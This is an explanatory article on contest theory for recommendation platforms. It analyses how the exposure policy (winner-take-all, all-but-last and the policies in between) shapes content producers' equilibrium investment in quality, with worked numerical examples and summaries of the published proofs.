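# How content producers compete for a recommender's top slot, and how the platform's prize policy shapes their investment in quality

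## What game do content producers play on a recommendation platform?

A recommender system is software that picks which few items from a large catalogue a viewer will see, such as the next video, the next song or the top row of films. Producers make those items, usually at their own expense and before they know whether anyone will watch. Viewers tend to follow recommendations, so the software largely determines who gets an audience, and producers adapt to it. Musicians, for instance, have changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment scheme (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022, *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*). A rule for handing out recommendations therefore affects both which of today's videos a viewer watches and how good next month's videos will be. Economists treat such problems as contests, and most of the tools come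 from contest theory, the study of how hard people try for different prizes.

### Five videos and one slot

Suppose five producers each make a video for the same audience, and the platform has one slot to fill when a viewer opens the app. Each producer makes one item of content, at a cost that rises with its quality. The number of producers is n, so here n = 5. Quality, q, is a number that is zero or higher, and a viewer who watches an item of quality q gets a benefit of q.

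Making an item of quality q costs c(q) = q^β, where the cost exponent β (beta) is positive. When β = 1, each further unit of quality costs the same as the one before. When β is above 1, each further unit costs more, which economists call convex cost. At β = 2, for example, twice the quality costs four times as much. Convex cost is probably the normal case for creative work, where the final polish takes the longest. Raising β also lowers the cost of any quality between 0 and 1 (a quality of 0.5 costs 0.25 at β = 2 and about 0.06 at β = 4), so comparing a low β with a high one doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

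The platform announces an exposure policy in advance. This is a list of probabilities p = (p1, p2, ..., pn), in which pk is the chance that the platform shows the item with the k-th highest quality. The probabilities sum to 1 and never rise with k, so a better rank never hurts, and the platform breaks ties by lot. Only the order of the items matters; winning by a hair earns as much as winning by a mile. Two policies mark the ends of the range:

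- Winner-take-all always shows the top-ranked item, so p1 = 1 and every other pk is 0.
- All-but-last shows every item except the worst with equal probability, 1/(n-1). With five videos, four of them have a one-in-four chance each.

Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026), in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*, call these HardMax and UniformButLast.

A producer earns 1 if the platform shows the item and nothing otherwise. The expected payoff of a producer in rank k is therefore pk - q^β, where pk is the chance of being shown and q^β is the cost of producing quality q. For any β, a quality of 1 costs 1, which is the most a producer can earn, so no producer has a reason to go above it. Here is how five made-up videos would fare with β = 2.

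| Quality | Cost | Payoff, winner-take-all | Payoff, all-but-last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | -0.56 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | -0.36 | -0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | -0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | -0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | -0.01 | -0.01 |

Only the producer of the best video gains under winner-take-all, and that producer loses the most under all-but-last. Costs are the same in both cases because the producers had spent the money before the platform ranked the videos.

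This last feature makes the game an all-pay contest: every producer spends effort competing, but only the ranking decides who gets a prize. In the all-pay auction that Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) analyse in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, every bidder pays their bid, unlike in an ordinary auction, and only the highest bidder gets the item. Economists have used this model for lobbying, research races and job promotions. Content production fits it well because producers can't recover the hours they spend filming and editing, however few people watch the video. Jagadeesan and colleagues also point out that a digital good is cheap to copy, so the production cost doesn't grow with the audience. Siegel (2009), in *All-Pay Contests*, extended the analysis to players who compete for several identical prizes. This covers both of the extreme policies, since winner-take-all offers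 one prize and all-but-last offers n-1 equal ones.

### Why no producer can settle on one quality

To predict what producers will do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each producer, where no producer can gain by changing only their own. The quality levels of the five videos in the table are not an equilibrium, because under winner-take-all the leader could cut quality from 0.9 to 0.61, still win, and save 0.44 in cost.

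The five producers can't settle on a middling quality such as 0.4, because any one of them would gain by going slightly higher. At 0.4, each has a one-in-five chance of the slot and a payoff of 0.2 - 0.16 = 0.04. A producer who moves to 0.41 takes the slot for certain and earns 0.83. The others have the same incentive, so quality rises until it is close to 1 and the cost uses up nearly all of the prize. The losers would then do better to make nothing, but once they drop out, the leader can win with almost no effort, which gives them a reason to return. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no equilibrium with fixed qualities exists under winner-take-all, and Golrezaei and colleagues extended the result to every policy that treats any two ranks differently. Such an equilibrium exists only under equal exposure for all, pk = 1/n, where every producer makes an item of quality zero because higher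 quality earns nothing.

The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each producer draws a quality from a probability distribution and none gains by changing strategy alone. F(q) is the probability that a producer's draw is q or lower. An item's quantile, x = F(q), is its position in that distribution, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An item at x = 0.8 beats any one rival with probability 0.8. Quantiles are useful because a producer's chance of reaching each rank depends only on x.

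Golrezaei and colleagues proved that each policy other than equal exposure has exactly one symmetric mixed equilibrium, meaning one in which all producers draw their investment at random from the same distribution. Almost all the theory concerns this equilibrium. Video makers do not choose their production budgets by lottery, but Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the randomness as differences between producers, with some investing a lot, others a little, and none able to tell in advance exactly how much their rivals will invest. That seems a fair interpretation for a platform with many producers who do not know each other.

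The restriction to symmetric behaviour deserves more suspicion, because Baye and colleagues showed that with three or more equal players competing for a single prize there is also a continuum of asymmetric equilibria. At one extreme with three players, one always bids zero and the other two compete. Every player's expected payoff is zero in all of these equilibria, and total expected spending always equals the value of the prize, so an auctioneer who collects the bids expects the same revenue from each. The choice of equilibrium might matter to a platform, though, because with convex costs the same total spending produces different amounts of quality depending on how the producers split it. The usual defence of the symmetric case is that identical strangers can reach it without agreeing on who should sit out.

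### Two yardsticks for a policy

A platform can aim to raise either of two measures of quality. Quality shown is the expected quality of the item recommended to the viewer. Average quality is the expected quality averaged over all the items producers make, whether or not anyone sees them. For the five videos above, quality shown is 0.9 under winner-take-all and 0.575 under all-but-last, while average quality is 0.48 under both.

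Producers choose the quality of those videos after they learn the policy, so the policy affects both the quality shown and the average quality, and the two may not change in the same direction. If the videos already existed, the platform would maximise the quality shown by showing the best one, and no policy could change the average.

Quality shown matters because it is what viewers get. Golrezaei and colleagues call it user welfare, use engagement as a stand-in for it, and say that a platform's long-term success depends on it. They say that average quality, which they call "platform quality", matters for long-term trust and reputation. This second argument is weaker, because in a model where viewers see only what the platform recommends, a bad video harms nobody if it is never recommended. The reason to care about average quality has to come from outside the model, for instance from people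 who browse or search the catalogue themselves. In the older literature on workplaces, average quality is the more natural target, since an employer keeps everyone's output and not just the winner's. Golrezaei and colleagues leave the choice open by giving quality shown a weight α (alpha) between 0 and 1 and average quality the rest.

### From office promotions to recommendation feeds

The theory began with salaries. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) asked why firms would pay people by rank instead of by output. In their model, two workers each invest in skill early in life, and each one's output is skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output gets the larger of two prizes fixed in advance. How much they invest depends on the gap between the prizes, and if they are indifferent to risk, the contest leads to the same efficient investment as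 paying for each unit of output. Their best-known illustration is a vice-president whose salary may triple on the day of promotion to president. The person's skill hasn't tripled that day, but the salary makes sense as a prize that motivates everyone lower down.

Lazear and Rosen noted that the tournament model has an equilibrium with fixed investments only when luck matters enough, because luck blurs the effect of a small increase in investment. According to Baye and colleagues, the tournament becomes the all-pay auction as luck shrinks to nothing. A recommender that ranks items by quality without error leaves no room for luck, so its producers have to randomise their investments.

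Glazer and Hassin (1988), in *Optimal Contests*, asked how to divide prizes to get the most total output from contestants. In one of the two settings they described, everyone except the lowest performer should get the same prize (all-but-last). In the other, only the top performer should get a meaningful prize (winner-take-all). Both schemes were later applied to recommendation feeds.

Arpita Ghosh and Preston McAfee made exposure the prize in 2011, when they modelled websites that depend on user contributions, such as review forums and YouTube. *Social Computing and User-generated Content* (Ghosh, 2012) reviews this work. In the model, contributors want viewers' attention for whatever reason, good contributions take effort, and people choose whether to contribute. A site that gives out attention regardless of quality gets many low-quality contributions. Ghosh and McAfee showed that a simple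 rule for eliminating badly rated items could attract many contributions and still push quality towards the best possible as the audience grew. Ghosh and Hummel (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content*, got a similar result for the common practice of listing items in order of their ratings.

The 2022 model by Jagadeesan and colleagues added personalised recommendation. It represents each viewer and each item as a vector, or list of numbers. The system shows each viewer the item whose vector matches best, so the policy is winner-take-all for each viewer. Producers choose both a genre (the direction of the vector) and a quality (its length). When all viewers have the same taste, the choice of genre is trivial and producers compete only on quality, as in the game with five videos and one slot, except that the prize is now the whole audience.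 In April 2026, Golrezaei and colleagues let the platform choose the policy and asked which p it should pick. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (September 2026) models an algorithm that divides viewers' attention among advertisements and content of different categories and qualities, and can refuse exposure to anything below a minimum quality.

### The baseline assumptions

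The simplest version of the game, which the theory uses as its starting point, takes five things for granted:

- All producers are equal. They face the same cost function, so nobody has more talent, better equipment or an established following.
- Exposure is the only reward. Producers do not get cash bonuses from the platform, and they do not enjoy the work for its own sake.
- The number of producers is fixed. Nobody joins when the prizes look good or quits when they don't.
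- The platform measures quality perfectly, so the better item always gets the higher rank.
- Viewers are identical. They agree on which video is best.

None of these is true of a real platform, and some are less accurate than others. The first two leave out talent and money, which working producers probably care about most.

The game also assumes that producers choose at the same time, without seeing each other's work, that each makes a single item, and that the platform sticks to the policy it announced. The platform can also move exposure freely from one rank to another, because the probabilities only have to sum to 1. This holds with a single slot, because any showing that one video loses, another gains. Ghosh points out that it fails for a page that lists many answers. The people who read the fifth answer are mostly a subset of those who read the first, so hiding the fifth answer frees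 no attention for the first. The one-slot game therefore describes autoplay or a full-screen feed better than a page of ranked results.

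## How much quality do producers invest in under a given exposure policy?

Producers have to draw their quality at random, because a rival can beat any fixed quality with a slightly better item. How much they invest therefore depends on F, the distribution they draw from.

### Winner-take-all

The distribution F can't put positive probability on any single quality, because producers would then sometimes tie there, and each would gain by choosing a slightly higher quality. F can't have a gap either. If nobody ever made a video with quality between 0.3 and 0.4, a producer planning on 0.4 could drop to 0.3, beat the same rivals and save on production costs. The lowest quality in F must be zero, because a producer who chooses the lowest quality is certain to lose and would waste anything spent on it.

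Producers only mix between qualities that pay equally well, since otherwise they would drop the worse ones. Quality zero earns zero, so every other quality they play must earn zero too. An item of quality q wins if all n-1 rivals fall below it, which happens with probability F(q)^(n-1). The condition is therefore

F(q)^(n-1) - q^β = 0, which gives F(q) = q^(β/(n-1)) for q between 0 and 1.

For five producers and β = 2, this is the square root of q. Half of all videos have a quality below 0.25, one in ten is below 0.01, and about one in twenty is above 0.9. The condition holds at quality 0.5, for example, where a video beats each rival with probability 0.707 and all four with probability 0.25, which equals its cost. At 0.9, the chance of winning and the cost are both 0.81.

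An item at quantile x has quality x^((n-1)/β), so average quality is β/(β+n-1). The viewer sees the best of n draws, which has average quality βn/(βn+n-1). With n = 5 producers and β = 2, these averages are 0.333 and 0.714. Both averages fall as n grows.

Both also rise with β, by a lot. For five producers:

| Cost exponent β | Average quality | Quality shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.385 |
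| 1 | 0.200 | 0.556 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.714 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 10 | 0.714 | 0.926 |

Jagadeesan and colleagues describe the same pattern for two producers. Their qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at β = 1 and crowd towards 1 as β rises. Jagadeesan and colleagues explain that a higher β makes any quality below 1 cheaper to produce, so producers have to offer higher quality to stay competitive.

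A producer at quantile x spends x^(n-1), regardless of the cost exponent β. With five producers, the median producer spends 0.0625, which buys a quality of 0.0625 at β = 1, 0.25 at β = 2 and 0.5 at β = 4. Quality rises with β only because the same spending buys more of it, so the rise does not show that steep costs are good for viewers.

### Any other policy

Under winner-take-all, only the chance of coming first matters. For other policies we need the chance of landing in every rank. An item at quantile x beats each of its n-1 rivals with probability x. It comes k-th when exactly k-1 rivals finish above it and the other n-k finish below. There are C(n-1, k-1) ways to choose which rivals those are, so the chance of rank k is C(n-1, k-1) x^(n-k) (1-x)^(k-1). Multiplying each of these chances by the exposure pk and adding them up gives

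h(x) = Σ pk C(n-1, k-1) x^(n-k) (1-x)^(k-1), summed over k from 1 to n.

This is the chance that the platform shows an item at quantile x. With five producers and x = 0.8, the item comes first with probability 0.410, second with 0.410, third with 0.154, fourth with 0.026 and last with 0.002. Under winner-take-all, the platform shows it with probability 0.410. Under all-but-last, the probability is a quarter of 0.998, the chance that the item doesn't come last, or 0.250.

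The equal-profit argument works as before. Every quality that producers play must earn the same, and quality zero always comes last. If the last rank gets no exposure (pn = 0), that profit is zero, so the cost of each item equals its chance of appearing: q^β = h(x). The equilibrium quality at quantile x is therefore

q = h(x)^(1/β).

F is usually messy to find, because it requires solving a polynomial equation whose degree rises with the number of producers. But F is rarely needed, because, as Golrezaei and colleagues note, a producer can play the equilibrium by picking a number x at random between 0 and 1 and making an item of quality h(x)^(1/β). Costs don't have to follow a power function either. Zhu, Xie and Cheung (2025), in *Entry Barriers in Content Markets*, reach the same equation for any cost function that starts at zero and rises smoothly, as long as the top prize is less than the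 cost of a perfect item.

Glazer and Hassin assumed in 1988 that a symmetric equilibrium exists. The standard existence theorems don't apply, because a producer's payoff jumps whenever two items swap ranks. Golrezaei and colleagues proved existence using Philip Reny's 1999 theorem for games with such jumps. Uniqueness is easier to see. Since h rises steadily with x, each quality can correspond to only one quantile, so the equation fixes the whole distribution. No producer gains by choosing a quality above the top of this distribution, because an item at the top is already certain of first place and extra quality only adds cost.

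If the last rank also gets some exposure, pn, a producer who invests nothing comes last and still collects pn, so every producer earns pn in equilibrium. Quality at quantile x falls to (h(x) - pn)^(1/β), and the highest quality anyone produces is (p1 - pn)^(1/β). In effect, the platform gives every producer pn and has them compete for the remaining exposure.

Suppose the platform shows the best of the five videos 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, with β = 2. Average spending falls from 0.2 to 0.15 and average quality from 0.333 to 0.289. The quality shown to viewers falls further, from 0.714 to 0.536, because the best video is worse and viewers don't always get it. Golrezaei and colleagues proved that moving exposure from the last rank to the first raises both average quality and quality shown, for any number of producers and any β. In this model, guaranteeing every upload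 a minimum number of views therefore only weakens the incentive to invest in quality, though a platform that can't yet tell good items from bad may have other reasons to do it.

### Policies change who spends, not how much

In the symmetric equilibrium, all producers draw their quality from the same distribution, so before drawing, each is equally likely to end up in any of the n ranks. Each producer's expected exposure is therefore (p1 + ... + pn)/n = 1/n under every policy. When pn = 0, producers make zero profit on average, so each producer's cost averages 1/n and their total cost averages 1, the full value of the slot.

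In the baseline game, a platform can't get producers to spend more in total by switching between policies that give the last rank nothing. Producers as a group have no reason to prefer one of these policies to another, since all of them leave zero profit. The result holds for every β and every n.

The policy does change how spending is spread across producers. With five producers, the top fifth of the spending distribution accounts for 67% of all spending under winner-take-all and 25% under all-but-last. The bottom half accounts for 3% and 38%, respectively.

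Profits after the ranking also differ between the two policies, though they average zero under both. Under winner-take-all, the winner gains 0.444 on average and each of the four losers loses 0.111. Under all-but-last, four producers gain 0.028 each and the fifth loses 0.111.

The table shows the full base example, with five producers and β = 2. The middle column adds a policy that splits exposure equally between the top two.

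| | Winner-take-all | Top two share | All-but-last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality at x = 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.117 | 0.384 |
| Quality at x = 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.395 | 0.484 |
| Quality at x = 0.8 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.500 |
| Highest quality | 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Average spending | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average quality | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.437 |
| Quality shown | 0.714 | 0.583 | 0.468 |

The last two rows come from h. Average quality is the average of h(x)^(1/β) over all x. Quality shown is n times the average of h(x) × h(x)^(1/β) over all x, because each producer contributes the chance that the platform shows its item times the item's quality.

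Under all-but-last, no producer chooses a quality above 0.5, because the most exposure a producer can get is 0.25 and a quality of 0.5 already costs that much to produce. Many producers choose a quality just below this limit, with the top half of videos between 0.484 and 0.5. Under winner-take-all, the top half ranges from 0.25 to 1.

Average quality is higher under all-but-last because costs are convex, so the same total spending produces more quality when producers spread it evenly. Two producers who spend 0.04 and 0.36 make videos of quality 0.2 and 0.6, which average 0.4. If they spent 0.2 each, both videos would have quality 0.447. In the five-producer game, no policy with this budget can raise the average above that same value, the square root of 0.2. All-but-last reaches 0.437, about 98% of that limit. At β = 1, quality equals spending, and the average is 0.2 in every column.

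The quality of the videos shown moves in the opposite direction. Winner-take-all concentrates the money on a few ambitious videos and always shows the best one, whereas all-but-last makes the videos more similar in quality and picks at random among four of them.

### When quality has a ceiling

In the game so far, only the size of the prize limits quality. But some kinds of quality have a maximum. Zhu and colleagues treat quality as the probability that a viewer engages with an item after seeing it, which can't exceed 1. This maximum makes no difference under the cost function q^β, because an item of quality 1 costs 1 to produce and no rank's prize is larger than that. It starts to matter when an item of quality 1 costs less than the top prize.

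Zhu and colleagues work out the equilibrium for any cost of a perfect item, c(1), when the last rank gets nothing. If c(1) is at least p1, the quality ceiling doesn't constrain producers and the earlier formulas hold. If c(1) is at most 1/n, everyone makes a perfect item. In between, some producers make perfect items and the rest make much worse ones.

They illustrate this with three producers, a policy under which the top two share the exposure equally, and costs proportional to quality.

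| Cost of a perfect item | What producers make | Average quality | Average spending | Profit each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anything from 0 to 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Perfect items 77.5% of the time, otherwise 0 to 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Perfect items only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The middle row is unusual because no producer ever makes an item of quality between 0.5 and 1. Let y be the probability that a producer makes a perfect item. A producer who makes one gets a half-share unless both rivals also make perfect items, in which case the three tie and each gets a third. The expected reward for a perfect item is therefore 1/2 - y²/6. Setting this equal to the cost of 0.4 gives y² = 0.6, so y is about 0.775.

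An item of quality 0.9 comes last whenever both rivals make perfect items, which happens 60% of the time. It earns 0.5 the other 40% of the time, or 0.2 on average, but costs 0.36 to make. The producer would do better to spend another 0.04 on making it perfect, which would double the reward. The lowest quality that earns 0.2 is 0.5, which is where the lower group stops. About a quarter of producers are in that group, and their average quality is about 0.26.

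Even here, profits are zero and each producer still spends a third of the slot's value on average, as in the game without a ceiling. Producers make a profit only in the bottom row. There, all three items are perfect, and each producer gets a third of the exposure, spends a quarter of the slot's value and keeps the remaining 1/12 as profit. Rivals can't compete that profit away because no item can be better than perfect, and a producer who cut quality would come last and earn nothing. The constant-spending result therefore fails once a perfect item costs less than 1/n, because total spending then falls below the value of the slot.

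The exposure policy determines how far costs must fall before the quality ceiling affects producers. In the five-video game, the largest prize under all-but-last is 0.25, so the pool splits only when a perfect video costs between 0.2 and 0.25. Under winner-take-all, it splits at any cost between 0.2 and 1. If costs were half as high as in the base example, so that a perfect video cost 0.5, about 36% of producers under winner-take-all would make perfect videos and nobody else would go above 0.59. Under all-but-last, nobody would make a perfect video at that cost.

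Zhu and colleagues set aside the cases with perfect items for the rest of their paper. They think that on many platforms, where content goes out of date quickly, the rewards are too small to justify near-perfect work. That seems reasonable for quality in a broad sense. For narrower kinds of quality, such as picture resolution or correct spelling, a perfect item is easy to produce, so the upper limit on quality looks more relevant.

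### Equilibria in which some producers sit out

All of these numbers are for equilibria in which equal producers behave alike, but under winner-take-all with three or more producers, there are also equilibria in which they behave differently. The asymmetric equilibria that Baye and colleagues found are simplest to construct with three producers and β = 2. In the symmetric equilibrium for that case, each producer draws a quality uniformly between 0 and 1.

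Suppose there are three producers, A, B and C, and a quality cut-off of, say, 0.5. Above the cut-off, all three behave as in the symmetric equilibrium. C invests nothing half the time and otherwise makes a video of quality 0.5 or more. A and B compensate by making more videos just under the cut-off. For q below 0.5, each makes a video of quality q or lower with probability 2q².

No producer gains by changing its strategy. If A makes a video of quality 0.3, it beats B with probability 0.18. C is absent half the time, so A wins with probability 0.09, which equals the cost of making the video. A video of the same quality from C would have to beat both A and B, and has only about a 0.03 chance of doing so, so C does better to stay out of the lower range.

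Any cut-off from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium. At 0 the equilibrium is symmetric, and at 1, C never produces anything. Total spending is 1 at every cut-off, but quality depends on how producers divide that spending.

| Cut-off for C | Average quality | Quality shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (all alike) | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 | 0.486 | 0.753 |
| 1 (C sits out) | 0.444 | 0.800 |

With five producers, the gap is a little wider. If only two of them compete, the quality shown is 0.8, compared with 0.714 when all five do, and average quality across all five drops from 0.333 to 0.267. The predictions for winner-take-all are therefore somewhat uncertain, because we don't know which equilibrium producers play. This uncertainty isn't large enough to change the ranking in the base example, where all-but-last shows viewers a quality of only 0.468.

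Under all-but-last, no producer always sits out in equilibrium. If one of the five producers always made nothing, the other four would each be sure of a share of the exposure with almost no effort. They would all cut their quality towards zero, and the fifth could then overtake one of them with very little effort.

*Search Contests* (2026) argues that lopsided equilibria are implausible in a related game, in which players keep drawing entries at a cost and decide when to submit one. With three or more players, that game also has equilibria where some players are passive. But the passive players are indifferent between many strategies, so if the active ones occasionally submit a poor entry by mistake, a passive player has a reason to change strategy and the equilibrium no longer holds. The argument is weaker in the all-pay contest, where a producer who is sitting out would lose money by entering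 with a middling video. If A and B are the only competitors and C tries a quality of 0.5, C wins one time in sixteen and pays 0.25. Rare mistakes by A and B wouldn't make entering profitable.

Another defence of the symmetric equilibrium, that multiple equilibria arise only when producers are exactly equal, fails because even a tiny, publicly known difference in ability makes the equilibrium lopsided. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) cites a 2010 result by Siegel that contests with several prizes have a single equilibrium under mild conditions. For a single prize, Baye and colleagues restate an older theorem by Hillman and Riley that if the strongest player is better than the second, and the second better than the third, the only equilibrium has the top two competing and everyone else bidding zero. The symmetric equilibrium therefore requires that producers can't tell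 who is stronger, which is plausible for thousands of strangers uploading videos but much less so in a niche with three well-known channels.

### What randomising means for a real producer

Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the randomness as differences between producers. Zhu and colleagues instead interpret it as variety in one producer's output over time, described by F. News items and sports highlights go out of date within days, so the same producers compete repeatedly, and each can experiment with more and less ambitious items from one cycle to the next.

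Producers may also only appear to randomise. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, Amann and Leininger (1996) studied two bidders who each have private information, such as how much they value the prize. Each bidder makes a definite choice based on that information, but the choice looks random to the rival. Amann and Leininger showed that the equilibrium of this game can approximate the one with no private information.

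For a video maker, the private knowledge might be a free weekend or a good idea. The x in Golrezaei and colleagues' recipe can then be read as how favourable a producer's circumstances are that month. A producer in better circumstances makes a better video, and rivals can't predict how good it will be. Amann and Leininger's result covers only two players, so it doesn't show which equilibrium three or more would reach.

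If the randomness stands for differences between producers, the same people should make the elaborate videos month after month, whereas if it comes from experiments or passing circumstances, a producer's quality should vary from one item to the next. Either way, the equal-profit condition implies that a producer who spends weeks on a video should make no more profit, on average, than one who posts something in five minutes. If the people who make the best videos also earn steady profits, either they have an advantage the others lack or competition for the slot is weaker than the baseline assumes.

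## Which exposure policy brings out the best content?

All policies that give the last rank no exposure lead producers to spend the same total amount. They differ only in how that spending is spread across items and which items viewers see. The best choice among them depends on whether the platform wants to raise the quality of what viewers see or the average quality of all items.

Both measures come from h(x), the chance that the platform shows an item at quantile x:

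average quality = ∫ h(x)^(1/β) dx,

and

quality shown = n ∫ h(x)^(1+1/β) dx,

where the integrals run from 0 to 1. Both formulas have the same form, ∫ h(x)^r dx, with r = 1/β for average quality and r = 1 + 1/β for quality shown. One result about that integral therefore answers both questions.

### Moving exposure up the ranking

Majorization is a mathematical way to compare how unequally two policies divide exposure. Policy p majorizes policy p′ if, for every k, the top k ranks together get at least as much exposure under p as under p′. Equivalently, the platform can turn p′ into p by moving exposure from worse ranks to better ones. Winner-take-all majorizes every other policy. Among policies that give the last rank no exposure (pn = 0), all-but-last is the most equal, and all the others majorize it. Some pairs of policies can't be ordered this way. For example, with five producers, an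 equal split between the top two gives the best item 50% of the exposure and the best two 100%, while a split of 60%, 20% and 20% gives the best item 60% but the best two only 80%.

A measure is Schur-convex if it never falls when exposure moves up the ranking, and Schur-concave if it never rises. As long as pn = 0, a platform should choose winner-take-all to maximize a Schur-convex measure and all-but-last to maximize a Schur-concave one.

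To find out which kind ∫ h(x)^r dx is, suppose the platform moves a little exposure, ε, from rank i+1 to rank i. Items below quantile 1 - i/n lose expected exposure, because they are more likely to finish in rank i+1 than in rank i, and items above it gain. With five producers, moving exposure from second place to first hurts items below x = 0.8 and helps items above it. An item at x = 0.8 is unaffected, which is why its quality in the base example with β = 2 is 0.640 both when the winner takes all the exposure and when the top two share it.

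Golrezaei and colleagues calculate the effect of this move on the integral. It is

ε · r(r-1)/n · ∫ h(x)^(r-2) h′(x) b(x) dx,

where h′ is the slope of h and b(x) is the chance that exactly i out of n random draws land above quantile x. Nothing under the integral is ever negative, so only r(r-1) decides the sign. The integral rises when r is above 1, falls when r is between 0 and 1, and stays the same when r = 1.

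The same result follows without calculus. The average of h(x) is 1/n under every policy, so moving exposure up the ranking shifts spending from weak items to strong ones. When costs are convex, concentrated spending produces less total quality, so average quality falls. But the chance that the platform shows an item equals what its producer spent on it, so quality shown is the sum, over all items, of cost times quality. Doubling an item's cost more than doubles that product, whatever β is, so concentrating the spending always raises quality shown.

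### The best policy for a single goal

Golrezaei and colleagues find that the best policy for quality shown has a power r above 1 at every β. The best policy for average quality has r = 1/β, which is above 1 only when β is below 1.

| Goal | β below 1 | β = 1 | β above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality shown | Winner-take-all | Winner-take-all | Winner-take-all |
| Average quality | Winner-take-all | Any policy with pn = 0 | All-but-last |

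The policy that suits viewers is therefore the same for any cost exponent β, so the platform doesn't need to know β to choose it. Producers can also trust the platform to stick to winner-take-all, because once the videos exist, a platform that cares about viewers wants to show the best one. Under all-but-last, the platform has to keep showing the second, third and fourth best videos even though the best one is available. If producers expect it to show only the best one instead, they will behave as if the policy were winner-take-all.

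Golrezaei and colleagues present the bottom right cell, where nearly every producer gets equal exposure, as a case in which fairness serves the platform's own interest. That holds only if the platform cares enough about average quality to give up a good deal of quality shown.

### Why the linear case looks contradictory

Published results for linear costs (β = 1) seem to conflict. Golrezaei and colleagues credit Glazer and Hassin with proving that all-but-last gives the highest average quality, but prove in their own theorem that every policy with pn = 0 does equally well.

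The two results are consistent because contestants in *Optimal Contests* value a prize of p at u(p), where u is their utility function. If u flattens out, two half-size prizes are worth more in total than one full prize. Suppose u(0) = 0 and the last rank gets nothing. Contestants then spend as much in total as the prizes are worth to them, which is u(p1) + u(p2) + ... + u(pn). If u is the square root and five contestants compete for a total prize of 1, split equally among the winners, total spending is 1 under winner-take-all, 1.41 when the top two share and 2 under all-but-last. If contestants are risk-neutral (u(p) = p), total spending is 1 in all three cases. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, also attribute Glazer and Hassin's prize sharing to risk aversion.

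Which version fits a platform depends on what pk means to the producer. With one viewer, pk is the probability of getting that view. The producer gets the view or nothing, so expected utility is proportional to pk even if the producer is risk-averse. With a million viewers, pk is a share of the audience, and a producer who values the first hundred thousand views much more than the next hundred thousand fits Glazer and Hassin's model. All-but-last would then raise spending even at β = 1, so the tie in the table depends on utility being proportional to pk.

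In the second setting in Glazer and Hassin's paper, contestants differ in ability and know only their own, and only the top performer should get a meaningful prize. Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Contests with Incomplete Information and Convex Effort Costs*, notes that Glazer and Hassin solved this problem only for uniformly distributed abilities and linear costs.

### How far apart the two goals are

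The two goals conflict much more in a larger market than they do with five producers. Here are the figures for 101 producers, again with β = 2.

| | Average quality | Quality shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner-take-all | 0.020 | 0.669 |
| All-but-last | 0.099 | 0.100 |

Under winner-take-all, most of the 101 producers make videos of almost zero quality. Only four or five videos have a quality above 0.1, and the viewer sees the best of them. Under all-but-last, almost every video has a quality close to 0.1, so it hardly matters which one the platform shows.

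Golrezaei and colleagues prove that, for any β above 1, the average quality under winner-take-all becomes a vanishing fraction of the best possible average as n grows. They conclude that giving exposure to lower ranks is crucial. But the quality that viewers see falls towards zero under all-but-last as n grows, while under winner-take-all it approaches β/(β+1), or two-thirds when β = 2. The theorem alone therefore doesn't justify sharing exposure, because the better policy depends on how much weight the platform puts on items that viewers don't see.

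### Aiming for both at once

Suppose the platform gives quality shown a weight α and average quality the rest, and maximises the weighted sum. For β up to 1, winner-take-all remains a best policy, since it is at least as good as any other policy for both goals. For β above 1, one part of the sum is Schur-convex and the other Schur-concave, and there is no general reason for such a sum to have a simple maximum. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that it does have one. For every α, every β and every number of producers, any optimal policy satisfies

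p1 ≥ p2 = p3 = ... = p(n-1) ≥ pn = 0.

The top item may get extra exposure, the bottom one gets none, and everything in between gets the same.

The proof starts by asking how much the platform's score rises if rank i gets slightly more exposure. Call this d_i. It is a weighted average over quantiles,

d_i = ∫ w(x) a_i(x) dx,

where a_i(x) is the chance that an item at quantile x finishes i-th. The weight w(x) has two parts. The part that comes from quality shown grows with x, because extra exposure for good items is worth more to viewers. The part that comes from average quality shrinks with x when β is above 1, because a little extra spending improves a cheap item more than an expensive one. Together they give a curve that first falls and then rises, though it may do only one of the two.

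The values d_1, d_2, ..., d_(n-1) also fall and then rise as we go down the ranking. The proof uses a property called total positivity. If we put the chances a_i(x) in a table, with ranks along one side and quantiles (in the right order) along the other, every square block of the table has a positive determinant. Samuel Karlin connected this property to sign changes in 1964. When the weights in an average come from such a table, the averages can't cross any fixed level more often than the original curve does. Since w(x) crosses a level at most twice, first going below it and then coming back up, the same is true of the d_i. Exposure is therefore worth most near the top or near the bottom of the ranking, and least somewhere in the middle.

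The platform can't just give the extra exposure to the second-worst item, because exposure pk must never rise with rank k. Golrezaei and colleagues account for this constraint using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard test for a maximum under inequality constraints. They show that every policy that steps down at some other rank leads to a contradiction.

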